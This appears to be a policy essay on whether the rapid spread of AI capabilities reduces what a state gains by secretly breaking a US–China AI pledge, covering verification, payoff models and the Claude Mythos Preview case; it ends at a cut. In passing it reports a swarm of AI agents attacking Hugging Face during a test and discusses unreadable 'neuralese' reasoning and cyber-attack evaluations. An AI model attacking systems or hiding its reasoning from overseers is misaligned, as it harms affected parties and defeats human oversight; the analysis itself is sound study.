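# Does the rapid spread of AI capabilities limit what a state gains by secretly breaking an AI pledge?

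## What a secretly broken AI pledge gains, and how AI capabilities spread

When rival states agree to limit a weapon or technology, each runs the risk that the other will secretly break the agreement and gain an advantage before anyone notices. An agreement between the United States and China to hold back on artificial intelligence (AI) would carry the same risk. However, AI capabilities have so far spread quickly from the developers that reach them first to those behind. If that continues, a secret lead may not last long enough to be worth much. The same spread could also undermine the efforts of a state that keeps its word, since holding back achieves little if the capability spreads from elsewhere.

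Suppose that in January two governments agree not to train any AI model stronger than the best existing ones. One of them lets a trusted laboratory keep training in a data centre the other doesn't know about. By July the laboratory has a clearly better model, which it doesn't release but uses for cyber operations, weapons research and designing the next model. In November a defector tells the other government, which frees its own developers from the promise, and by the following May they have a model as good as the July one. The first government had a model of that quality ten months before the second did.

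A pledge here means any promise between states to limit some AI activity or set conditions on it, whether or not the promise is legally binding. The cheater is the state that secretly breaks the pledge, and the complier is the state that keeps it.

### Where the talks and the pacing proposals stand

No pledge like the one in the example exists. The US and China decided in November 2023 to hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva six months later. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. In late September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That same week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to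 Washington, they agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The two official announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides also expected to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states explicitly that none of this involves a commitment to slow AI development. At the Shenzhen summit on November 19, Donald Trump spoke against global AI rules while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects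 Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The summit did produce one substantive understanding. Bessent said the next day that both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work in practice, as Udinmwen pointed out a week later in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

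In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies backed a more ambitious idea in an open letter, which asked the US government to support international efforts to "pace" the frontier of automated AI development. The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that anyone has reached at a given time, and the public frontier counts only released models. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) notes that the letter didn't specify a mechanism. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

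The most prominent plan is that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Two developments prompted it. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
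2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and with due regard to the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei's November 2026 follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in training infeasible and undesirable. It outlines US legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without waiting for people. It also recommends that the United States keep its export controls on chips while seeking coordination with China.

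That last condition is a likely sticking point. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten to restrict trade to bring about a mutual deal. Bessent rejected a pause in September because "the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress optimistically reads this remark as leaving room for a different answer if China cooperates. Around the same time, Chinese state television asked for any talks to start by separating genuine security threats from technological competition.

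### Three kinds of pledge

These talks and proposals mix promises of different kinds, and cheating pays differently under each.

States might pledge to limit AI capability or training by promising to build no model above a certain capability level, to use no more than a certain amount of compute (the computing power that developers use to train, test and run models), or to advance the frontier no faster than an agreed rate. Amodei's speed limits would become a pledge of this kind if governments agreed to them with each other. A state that breaks such a pledge ends up with a better model than its rival, so what it gains depends heavily on how quickly the rival can copy that model's capabilities.

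States can also promise to test their models or to secure them against theft and misuse. A state that secretly skips the tests saves money and time, and its lead is roughly the time saved. A state that skimps on security also makes its own models easier to steal, which reduces its gain. The planned US–China exchange on testing comes close to this kind of pledge, though comparing methods is a much weaker commitment than promising to apply them.

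The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions is a promise about how the two states use AI. Both may have the same model, and a state that cheats gains from how it uses that model, for instance by letting weapons fire faster than a human could approve. To match that, the complying state has to change its orders and perhaps refit its forces, but it doesn't need to copy a model. The spread of capabilities therefore matters little for pledges about use. Most of the difficulty concerns limits on capability or training, which the two governments have not agreed to.

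A state would gain almost nothing by cheating on some pledges. The Center for American Progress proposes that the United States and China both publish their research on keeping AI systems under human control. It argues that the United States might still benefit even if China didn't publish its own, because Chinese developers could build the American findings into models used worldwide.

### How to count the gain

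The cheater's gain is the size of its lead multiplied by how long the lead lasts. One can express the size in months of ordinary progress, or in points on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one measure of model capability. The duration depends on two intervals. The detection delay runs from the start of the cheating to the moment the complier learns of it. The recovery time is what the complier then needs to match the cheater. The lead itself begins only when the cheater has something better to use, so:

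duration of the lead = detection delay + recovery time − time the cheater spent building

In the example, the detection delay was ten months (January to November), the recovery time six months (November to May) and the building time six months (January to July), so the lead lasted 10 + 6 − 6 = 10 months. If the secret model was six months of ordinary progress ahead, the gain is 6 × 10 = 60 units, which are useful only for comparing cases. If copying had cut the recovery time from six months to two, the lead would have lasted six months and the gain would have fallen by 40 per cent, to 36 units.

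Suppose the defector had come forward only after two years. The lead then lasts 24 months if recovery takes six months, and 20 if it takes two. Fast copying removes only a sixth of the gain, even on the generous assumption that the defector made no further progress. Quick recovery helps a complier most when it also finds out early. This is one reason so much writing on pacing deals with verification, which means checking, by technical and other means, that a state keeps its promise. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from amodo, argues that verification tools would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government to use the bilateral dialogue to prepare these tools.

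Leaked knowledge does not reduce the violator's lead until the complying state learns of the breach. Before then, that state will keep its pledge and not build the better model, even if its engineers have already learned the method from a rival's former employee. The leak may make the complying state suspicious, however, and it will help the state catch up faster once it considers itself free to act.

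Recovery time also differs from lag, the time between a leader reaching a capability level and a follower reaching it. Researchers can estimate lags from the models that companies release, and some developers are known as fast followers because they seldom make advances first but soon match them. But a follower chasing a released product has usually been free to train all along, and can study the product from the day it comes out. A complier that has held back for a year and then learns of a secret model starts from a worse position, unless it has idle data centres and unused ideas. Measured lags are therefore a rough guide to recovery time, and probably underestimate it when the secret is well kept.

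Multiplying size by duration gives a small lead held for ten months the same value as a lead ten times larger held for one. The large, short lead could be far more dangerous if it were enough for a crippling cyberattack, or if the cheater used it to build still better models and widen the gap. Amodei's worry about self-improving AI supports this concern. By contrast, Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that anyone who speaks of an AI lead should specify which capabilities, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination when industry, energy and logistics also matter. The product of size and duration is a reasonable first measure if a lead gives its benefits gradually, but it fails if there is some threshold beyond which the complier can no longer recover.

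### Five ways capabilities spread

Capabilities pass from a leader to a follower through five main channels, which differ in how much they depend on the leader releasing something.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Followers get the capability itself on the day of release, and the developer cannot take it back. Capabilities spread this way only if the developer decides to publish the weights. Chinese companies have made such releases central to their country's AI strategy, while the leading American laboratories mostly keep their weights private, according to the Center for American Progress.

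Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The leader can keep its weights private, but the follower must be able to query the model and collect its answers, so in practice the leader must have released it at least as a paid service. White House officials publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models after the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

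Followers can also build their own version of a method from a published paper, or even from a rumour that a certain approach works. The best-known case of a follower closing in on a new kind of model within months is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The leader does not need to release a model for this to happen, but some information has to get out, and a successful product often shows that a line of research is worth pursuing.

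AI capabilities can spread even when a developer releases nothing. Researchers who change employers or countries take know-how with them, including knowledge of what failed, which papers seldom report. Intruders and insiders can also steal weights, code or documents.

A state that secretly breaks a pledge will normally keep the resulting model as a withheld model, which its developer uses internally or shares with a few partners but does not release. Others then have no open weights to copy, and they cannot distill the model unless somebody gains access to it from inside. Withholding the model also reduces the flow of ideas. Capabilities can still spread through people and theft, but a state with something to hide will guard against both. Fast copying among companies that sell their models to the public therefore does not show that a secret military or government project would lose its lead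 as quickly.

### Two questions, and which state cheats

The spread of capabilities raises two questions. The first is whether it keeps the gain from a secret breach small enough that breaking a pledge is not worth the risk. The second is whether a state that keeps its pledge slows anything down if capabilities spread anyway, or only gives up its own progress while others reach the same point. A person could consistently answer yes to the first question and still think restraint is pointless, because the copying that erodes a cheater's lead might also spread dangerous capabilities that exceed any limit the complying state respects.

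What a state gains by secretly breaking a pledge may depend on which state cheats, because the United States leads in AI. Anthropic, which has a commercial stake in the matter and supports export controls, writes that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, the ingredient it considers most important for frontier models. Bessent judged China to be "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. If the United States cheated, it would be extending an existing lead, and China would have to catch up with less compute and without access to the American model. If China cheated, it would have to close the existing gap before it could lead, and the United States, once it found out, could respond with more computing power and perhaps with withheld models of its own. But China has more reason to resent a pledge that freezes both countries in their current positions. If Salib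 is right that China will refuse to settle for second place, it may have the stronger motive to cheat, even though it would have further to go to gain a secret lead.

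## The view that fast copying leaves a cheater little to gain

A government that secretly breaks an AI pledge must pay for hidden data centres and keep the people who work in them quiet. If the secret gets out, the other state will probably stop complying and may retaliate in other ways, for instance through trade. The cheater then faces the unrestrained race that the pledge was meant to prevent. In return, it has a better model than its rival until the rival catches up. If that takes only months, even a purely self-interested government would keep the pledge, because the race and the distrust could last for years.

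Hardly anyone has made this argument in full, but several works contain parts of it. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward, so a large lead is hard to gain. They also doubt that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field, could dominate the others. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* lists common reasons to doubt that a developer could hide AI systems that were rapidly improving themselves: foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and leaks become more likely as the project grows in importance and more people know about it.

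*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a work on chips that can prove or enforce compliance with rules, links short leads to a weaker incentive to cheat. If an agreement only lets each state check on the other, a state that discovers a breach can drop the agreement immediately and start building. The defector then struggles to build a large lead, so it has less reason to defect. The response could take longer if the chips themselves enforced the limits, because the complying state would first have to find a way to switch off the restrictions on its own hardware.

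Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table of payoffs to set out the case for racing, which they reject. Two states get 3 points each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state then does better by racing whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But the cheater keeps getting 4 only if the other state never reacts. If the other state discovers the breach and starts racing too, the cheater gets 4 for a while and 2 from then on. With these numbers, cheating beats mutual restraint only if the cheater can race alone for more than half of the period it cares about. The exact share means little, since only the order of the payoffs matters in their table, but a quick enough response does leave the cheater worse off than under mutual restraint.

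However, a quick response does not reassure a state that expects its rival to race, because 2 points are still better than 0. The argument also fails if the cheater gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else, before anyone can respond.

### Detection in time to respond

Nuclear arms control has long used a test of verification that doesn't require inspectors to catch every breach. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator in the Reagan administration, explained it to the Senate in connection with the 1988 debate on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. He considered verification effective if the United States can detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee used this definition again in 2010, in *Senate Executive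 Report 111-6*, when it judged New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons. Defense Secretary Robert Gates similarly wrote to the committee that he wanted the United States to be able to detect and answer a significant Russian breach well before it threatened national security.

American officials used this idea before Nitze put it into words. In the 1970s they called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they expected to detect significant violations in time to offset them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Reagan's officials found this too lenient, because they thought the Soviet Union might break provisions of no military importance and that the United States would suffer politically if it seemed to tolerate this. They introduced "effective verification" as a stricter standard, though the two looked much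 alike in practice. According to Ford's *FMCT Verification* (2009), James Baker, Secretary of State during the negotiations on the 1991 START treaty, added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations. Baker's addition would matter for an AI pledge, since a state could get ahead through many training runs that each exceed the limit only slightly.

Writers on AI have adopted a similar aim. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten ways to detect non-compliance and treats "early and reliable warning signs" as the ideal.

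Short recovery times make Nitze's test easier to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret AI project would become militarily useful after two years. Inspectors would have to find it within six months if the complying state needed 18 months to match it, but they would have 18 months if that state needed only six. States could then accept less intrusive inspections, which would make a pledge easier to negotiate. The Senate committee noted that most militaries are reluctant to disclose military information.

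Under New START, the United States kept spare warheads in storage and room for them on its missiles and bombers, so it could load them quickly if Russia cheated. The committee concluded that this reserve lowered the benefit Russia could expect from any violation. A state that keeps an AI pledge could hold a comparable reserve of idle data centres and experienced researchers. But the committee also noted that Russia might fear the United States would use its reserve to break out of the treaty, and might build up a reserve of its own.

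A state that keeps the pledge must also be willing and able to respond when another breaks it. During the 1970s and 1980s, many American analysts thought that the United States would do nothing about Soviet violations, even if it detected them, because it lacked the military capability or political will. When the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States could do little except publicise the evidence and prepare for possible attacks. A government that had held back its AI industry because it considered the technology dangerous might also hesitate to resume development at full speed.

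Nitze's test is hardest to pass when even a small breach is significant at once. Ford gives the example of a world that has abolished nuclear weapons, where a single hidden bomb would matter immediately. Thirty extra weapons would matter much less among states that already had hundreds. AI would resemble the disarmed world if a slightly better model could soon build much better ones. If each improvement brings only a modest benefit, AI is closer to the world of large arsenals, and it is much more plausible that a cheater would gain little.

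### A worked example

In the previous section's example, the cheater's lead stayed constant. A lead that grows for as long as the secret lasts is more realistic. The numbers below are only illustrative.

The complier stands still while the cheater gains one month of progress per month. The complier finds out after D months, when the cheater is D months ahead, and then closes the gap steadily over R months. D is the detection delay and R the recovery time. To get the total advantage, one adds up the size of the gap over the whole period. On a graph, the gap rises in a straight line from zero to D and then falls back to zero, and the total is the area under the two lines:

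total advantage = D²/2 + D × R/2

The first term covers the time before discovery and the second the time after. If the complier finds out after 12 months and needs 18 to recover, the total is 72 + 108 = 180. If faster copying cuts the recovery time to 6 months, the total falls by 40 per cent, to 72 + 36 = 108. But even if the complier could copy everything on the day it found out, 72 would remain, because the cheater would already have had a year with a lead averaging six months.

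No amount of copying after the discovery can reduce that remainder, because it is the advantage the cheater had while the complier saw no reason to catch up. Only earlier detection can reduce it, and the table shows what happens if the complier finds out after 6 months instead of 12.

| | Recovery takes 18 months | Recovery takes 6 months | Recovery is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection after 12 months | 180 | 108 | 72 |
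| Detection after 6 months | 72 | 36 | 18 |

Halving the detection delay from 12 months to 6 cuts the floor to a quarter, from 72 to 18. A complier that detects the cheating after 6 months and takes another 18 months to recover is as well off as one that detects it after 12 months and recovers instantly.

The formula treats detection time and recovery time as independent, but a larger gap will normally take longer to close. If the complier closes the gap by two months every month, recovery takes half as long as detection did. The total is then 108 if detection takes 12 months and 27 if it takes 6, so early detection matters even more.

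The floor probably overstates the cheater's gain in the first months, when the new model is unfinished or hardly better than the old one. It understates the gain if the cheater uses its year to secure an advantage that outlasts the lead, such as hidden access to the complier's military networks.

### When the state that is behind cheats

In the example, both states start at the same level. In reality the United States leads, so fast copying has opposite effects depending on who cheats. If the United States cheats, fast copying helps China catch up sooner, provided there is something China can copy. But if China cheats, fast copying also helps it reach the level at which the United States has stopped, which leaves the United States less time to notice the breach.

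In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between a leading state and a follower. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. If it starts cheating when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to reach the frontier, which the pause holds fixed. Gan takes the 12-month figure from an earlier scenario. The leader has about that long to find out and respond. But both states keep adding computing power during the pause, so a breach that starts later takes less time to succeed. If the follower started cheating in month 24, it would need only 5.74 months.

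As this response window shrinks, the two states need more monitoring to deter cheating, and neither will pay more for monitoring than the agreement is worth to it. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive once the window falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring costs half as much, the states can keep cooperating until month 31.8, but if it costs twice as much, they can't sustain the agreement even at the start. At the original cost, cooperation could last until month 25.5 instead of 18.9 if both states made a verified promise to do matching amounts of safety research.

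These dates depend on assumed payoffs and illustrative parameters, and Gan doesn't offer them as forecasts. But the model shows a weakness in the claim that fast copying discourages cheating, because a follower that can catch up quickly needs closer monitoring. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. However, a Chinese breach that only reached the frozen American level would make China equal to the United States. To get ahead, China would have to keep the breach secret for longer or continue advancing faster than the United States after discovery.

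The growing stock of chips would also help an honest state recover, but it creates a risk. AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of the future of AI, warns in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that compute left unused during an international agreement becomes "dry tinder", which could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It has therefore proposed a system of mutually assured compute destruction. This would deny the cheater its declared chips, but the honest state would also lose the reserve it needs to recover quickly.

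### Sharing technology as part of a deal

The leader in an AI race usually tries to prevent copying, but some proposals would make technology transfer part of the agreement. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether the leader could offer a rival a deal inspired by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). That treaty promises civilian nuclear technology to states that agree not to build nuclear weapons.

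Their model is a game between two states, a leader and a laggard, which differ in how much basic AI knowledge they have. It runs for an indefinite number of rounds, each with four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it a fixed amount.
2. Research may produce a discovery, which adds one unit of knowledge. It may also cause an accident that harms both states.
3. If the most advanced state has made a discovery, this may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither state knows in advance how much knowledge the breakthrough requires.
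4. The state with more knowledge decides how much of it, if any, to give to the other.

The leader gets the whole benefit of knowledge that only it has but splits the benefit of knowledge that both states have, so it normally has a reason to keep discoveries to itself. The first state to reach transformative AI receives a reward in every later round, and the other state receives a penalty in each of those rounds.

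The two can still strike a bargain in which the laggard stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, transformative AI, for itself. If the leader fails to share or the laggard does any research, both return to racing permanently.

The leader accepts because the bargain guarantees it first place and spares it the accidents that the laggard's research would cause. The laggard gets free access to a growing stock of technology that the leader has already tested.

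Whether both sides prefer this deal to a race depends on how far apart they are. In one numerical example, they cooperate if the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard would rather try to overtake. At three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning to prefer to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It doesn't always apply. If ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up the race even without a deal. Higher stakes can make cooperation easier. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader won't share at any gap because it no longer fears a race enough.

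Sharing technology can also sustain a deal when payments would not. If the leader paid the laggard to stay out of the race, the leader would pull further ahead with every discovery and could eventually stop paying without fear of being overtaken. A laggard that foresaw this would refuse the money. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader still has a reason to honour the deal. This resembles the argument about short leads, where a state hesitates to cheat a rival that can respond effectively.

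### Why sharing can work without verified compliance

Stafford and Trager also test two versions of the game in which one side can't see what the other is doing. In one version, the laggard can do research secretly, but making extensive use of its discoveries would reveal them, and an accident would also expose the research. Under some assumptions the laggard still prefers to comply, because secret research would cost money and risk accidents, while the leader already supplies technology for free. Cheating is least attractive when transformative AI is a long way off or when accidents are likely or very harmful.

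In the other version, the leader can hide its discoveries, so the laggard can't insist on a share of each new one. Instead, the leader hands over one unit at fixed intervals, and a missed delivery ends the bargain. This can also work, as long as each discovery has only a small chance of leading to transformative AI and the likelihood and value of discoveries are neither too low nor too high. The bargain can still collapse by accident, because the laggard can't tell whether the leader is cheating or has had a run of bad luck and has nothing new to share.

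Each version hides the actions of only one state, so neither shows that the bargain would survive if both states' actions were hidden. Stafford and Trager write that real agreements will often need some ability to detect large-scale cheating, which they expect to be visible through hiring and purchases.

The model's more serious limit is political, because the laggard gives up transformative AI and leaves it to the leader, which is close to the permanent second place that Salib expects China to reject. The model also treats AI progress as a stock of knowledge that states can count and hand over, and it leaves out differences in compute. A laggard with the methods but few chips might be unable to resume the race quickly enough to frighten the leader.

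Rapid copying could also undermine this kind of bargain. The leader can trade its technology for restraint only if the laggard can't easily get the technology some other way. Stafford and Trager therefore see limits on the spread of dangerous technology as a way to preserve the value of sharing it. If Chinese developers can soon reproduce most American advances, the United States has less to offer in return for a promise.

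The nuclear record gives the idea some support. Stafford and Trager count nine nuclear-armed states, although about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons. During the NPT negotiations, countries that could have built such weapons demanded guaranteed access to civilian nuclear technology, and the United States and the Soviet Union revised the draft treaty to include it. But security guarantees and alliances also helped persuade countries not to build the bomb. Some studies have found that states that receive civilian nuclear help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, because much of the knowledge serves both purposes. Similarly, knowing how to train a useful civilian AI model would help a state train a forbidden one.

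### Making all AI research public

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, takes deliberate spread much further. As Gan summarises it, Washington and Beijing decide in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence. They stop advancing the frontier in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, told Rodriguez and Cox in an interview that the scenario's first principle is buying time and its second is "total research transparency".

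The supplementary *AI 2040 transparency plan* would have companies publish nearly all their algorithms, code and experiments as the work went on. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on frontier models. The trained weights and much of the training data would remain secret, because stolen weights would greatly speed up covert projects and make misuse easier. To stop anyone smuggling weights out, the data centres would limit all outgoing information to about one megabyte per second, which is enough for algorithms but very slow for the huge files that contain a frontier model.

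The plan would weaken the incentive to cheat in two ways. A company that found a better algorithm would immediately share it with its competitors, so it would gain little from racing to find one. Companies could also avoid a risky technique if they could see that no competitor was developing it. The supplement gives the example of "neuralese", a form of AI reasoning that humans can't read. Many researchers would prefer to avoid it for safety reasons, but companies fear that a competitor will develop it first.

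Cheating inside the declared data centres would also become harder to hide. Outsiders could search the research records in ways a cheater could not predict, and might find something that a small team of government auditors had missed. A researcher at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of AI models, writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) that checking compliance would become almost trivial. Transparency would shorten the detection delay in the worked example. It would also shorten the recovery time, because the complier would already know the methods.

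The operators of a secret data centre outside the system would also benefit from this openness, because they could read the published research and keep their own discoveries to themselves. The transparency plan estimates that about 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under full transparency. The estimate falls to 47 per cent if researchers worked inside a secure boundary and only filtered reports came out, and to 14 per cent if they couldn't leave or communicate at all. The writers call these figures very rough and say that they aren't security experts. They still recommend full transparency, because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects.

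Their main safeguard is to limit the discovery of new algorithms and let progress come mostly from more compute. One of the scenario's defenders says in *Additional research for Plan A*, "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". A secret project would know the published methods but have far fewer chips to run them on. Even so, a median estimate in that discussion is that such a project would have computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, before allowing for the chance of detection. Transparency therefore makes it more important to find hidden chips.

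The United States would give up more than China under such a deal, because it has more secrets to publish. The METR researcher supports the idea but concedes that it would nearly wipe out the companies' valuable intellectual property and that the United States would lose much of its lead. According to the transparency plan, the leading companies and much of the US executive branch are likely to oppose it. The AI Futures Project considers full transparency less desirable if the United States acts alone than under an international deal, which would also require China to open its research and accept limits.

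A looser version of the idea needs no treaty. If spies and talkative employees keep revealing what each country's laboratories are doing, neither country can get far ahead, and each knows roughly what the other is doing. Poor security on both sides might then produce an uneasy balance. Its greatest value would probably be early warning, since the worked example shows how much the detection delay matters. But nothing ensures that the leaks are equal, and either government can improve its security without telling the other. A cheater would have good reason to seal off its secret project first, while still collecting whatever leaked from the complier's laboratories.

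## The view that a secret lead does not spread

The best-known cases of fast copying in AI began with a public release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several other labs produced similar models within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Both examples come from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

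A state that secretly breaks an AI pledge would release nothing, so its rival would have no product to study and, at first, no idea that there was anything to copy. A secret lead could therefore last even if all the evidence of fast copying is correct. The lead might even grow if the cheater also uses its model to build better ones.

### What secrecy closes off

If the cheater withholds its new model, rivals have no weights to download and, unless an insider gives them access, no answers to train on. The cheater would probably keep selling its older, permitted models, and rivals could keep learning from those, but this would take them little further than the pledge already allows.

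Secrecy also keeps other laboratories from learning that something can be done. Epoch AI compares this knowledge to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise that they can do it too and work hard to repeat it. AI laboratories use most of their compute for experiments, many of which produce nothing useful, so a follower that knows what has worked elsewhere can choose its experiments better. A secret project gives followers no such help until somebody discovers it, and even then they may learn only that a stronger model exists.

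Talkative staff and theft remain possible channels, though a government can narrow both by keeping the project small and watching its staff closely.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The nearest real case is Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. On April 7 the company announced the model but did not make it generally available, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Eleven outside launch partners, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access for defensive security work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*.

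The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

Unlike a state secretly breaking a pledge, Anthropic told the public about its model. Rivals could read about 245 pages of test results and examples of failures. They also learned that the model's cyber skills came from its general strength in coding, which suggested where to direct their own efforts. Anthropic traced the jump in capability to advances by its human researchers, but it kept the details of the method private as "research-sensitive".

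| Channel | Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | A cheater's secret model |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Closed | Closed |
| Distillation | Possible only through approved users | Closed unless an insider gives access |
| Ideas | Existence and test results public, method private | Closed until someone discovers the project |
| People | Open | Partly open |
| Theft | Partly open | Partly open |

Chinese companies soon responded to the announcement. On June 24 the cybersecurity firm 360 presented what it called a domestic answer to Mythos and said China could not do without such a capability (AsiaOne, *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The chief executive of Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, told Elon Musk that its GLM models would reach Mythos class before the first quarter of 2027 (Udinmwen, *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system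 wins through stable frontend patterns*, 2026). If Anthropic had kept Mythos secret, neither company would have had it as a target.

Some security researchers told the Wall Street Journal that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, was on par with Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios but trailed the American companies' models in other areas. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) summarises their findings. In tests by AISI, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and other models released four months before it. AISI cautioned that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jump that Mythos Preview made.

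In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was stronger at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network attack on average, against 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. If the two rounds of testing used similar settings, Kimi K3 is close to Opus 4.6 and well short of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects the weak cyber results with the allegation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. This is plausible, since a model trained on another's answers learns little about topics the other model refuses to answer questions about.

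The clearest early match for Anthropic's Mythos Preview was GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, another American company. Both models substantially exceeded the pace AISI had estimated in February, when it put the doubling time for AI's cyber capabilities at 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But OpenAI had even more compute than Anthropic and was already working at the frontier, so it may not have copied anything. A state that had stopped at an agreed limit would not have a parallel project so close to completion.

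Another possible route is to combine weaker models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Japan's Sakana AI said in June it could reach Mythos-level performance by switching between publicly available models. If that works in general, a follower can offset part of a secret lead without learning anything about the secret model. But it still needs strong public models to combine, and a pledge would hold those at the permitted level.

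On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards, to the general public (Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026)). Rivals had waited three and a half months from the first internal use for a public version, and they still could not freely query the model for the skills that had worried Anthropic. Fable 5 didn't respond to prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation, according to *Behold Mythos!*. The full-strength line, now at Mythos 5.2, is still available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The need to win customers and satisfy investors pushes a company towards release, but a government that is cheating has no such reason to end the secrecy.

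Withheld models also distort estimates of how far China is behind the US. CAISI, for example, counts only publicly released models. One comparison of released models, in the online discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at under two months. Accounting for Mythos, which Anthropic had been using since February, raised the estimate to about six months.

### Compute does not spread with ideas

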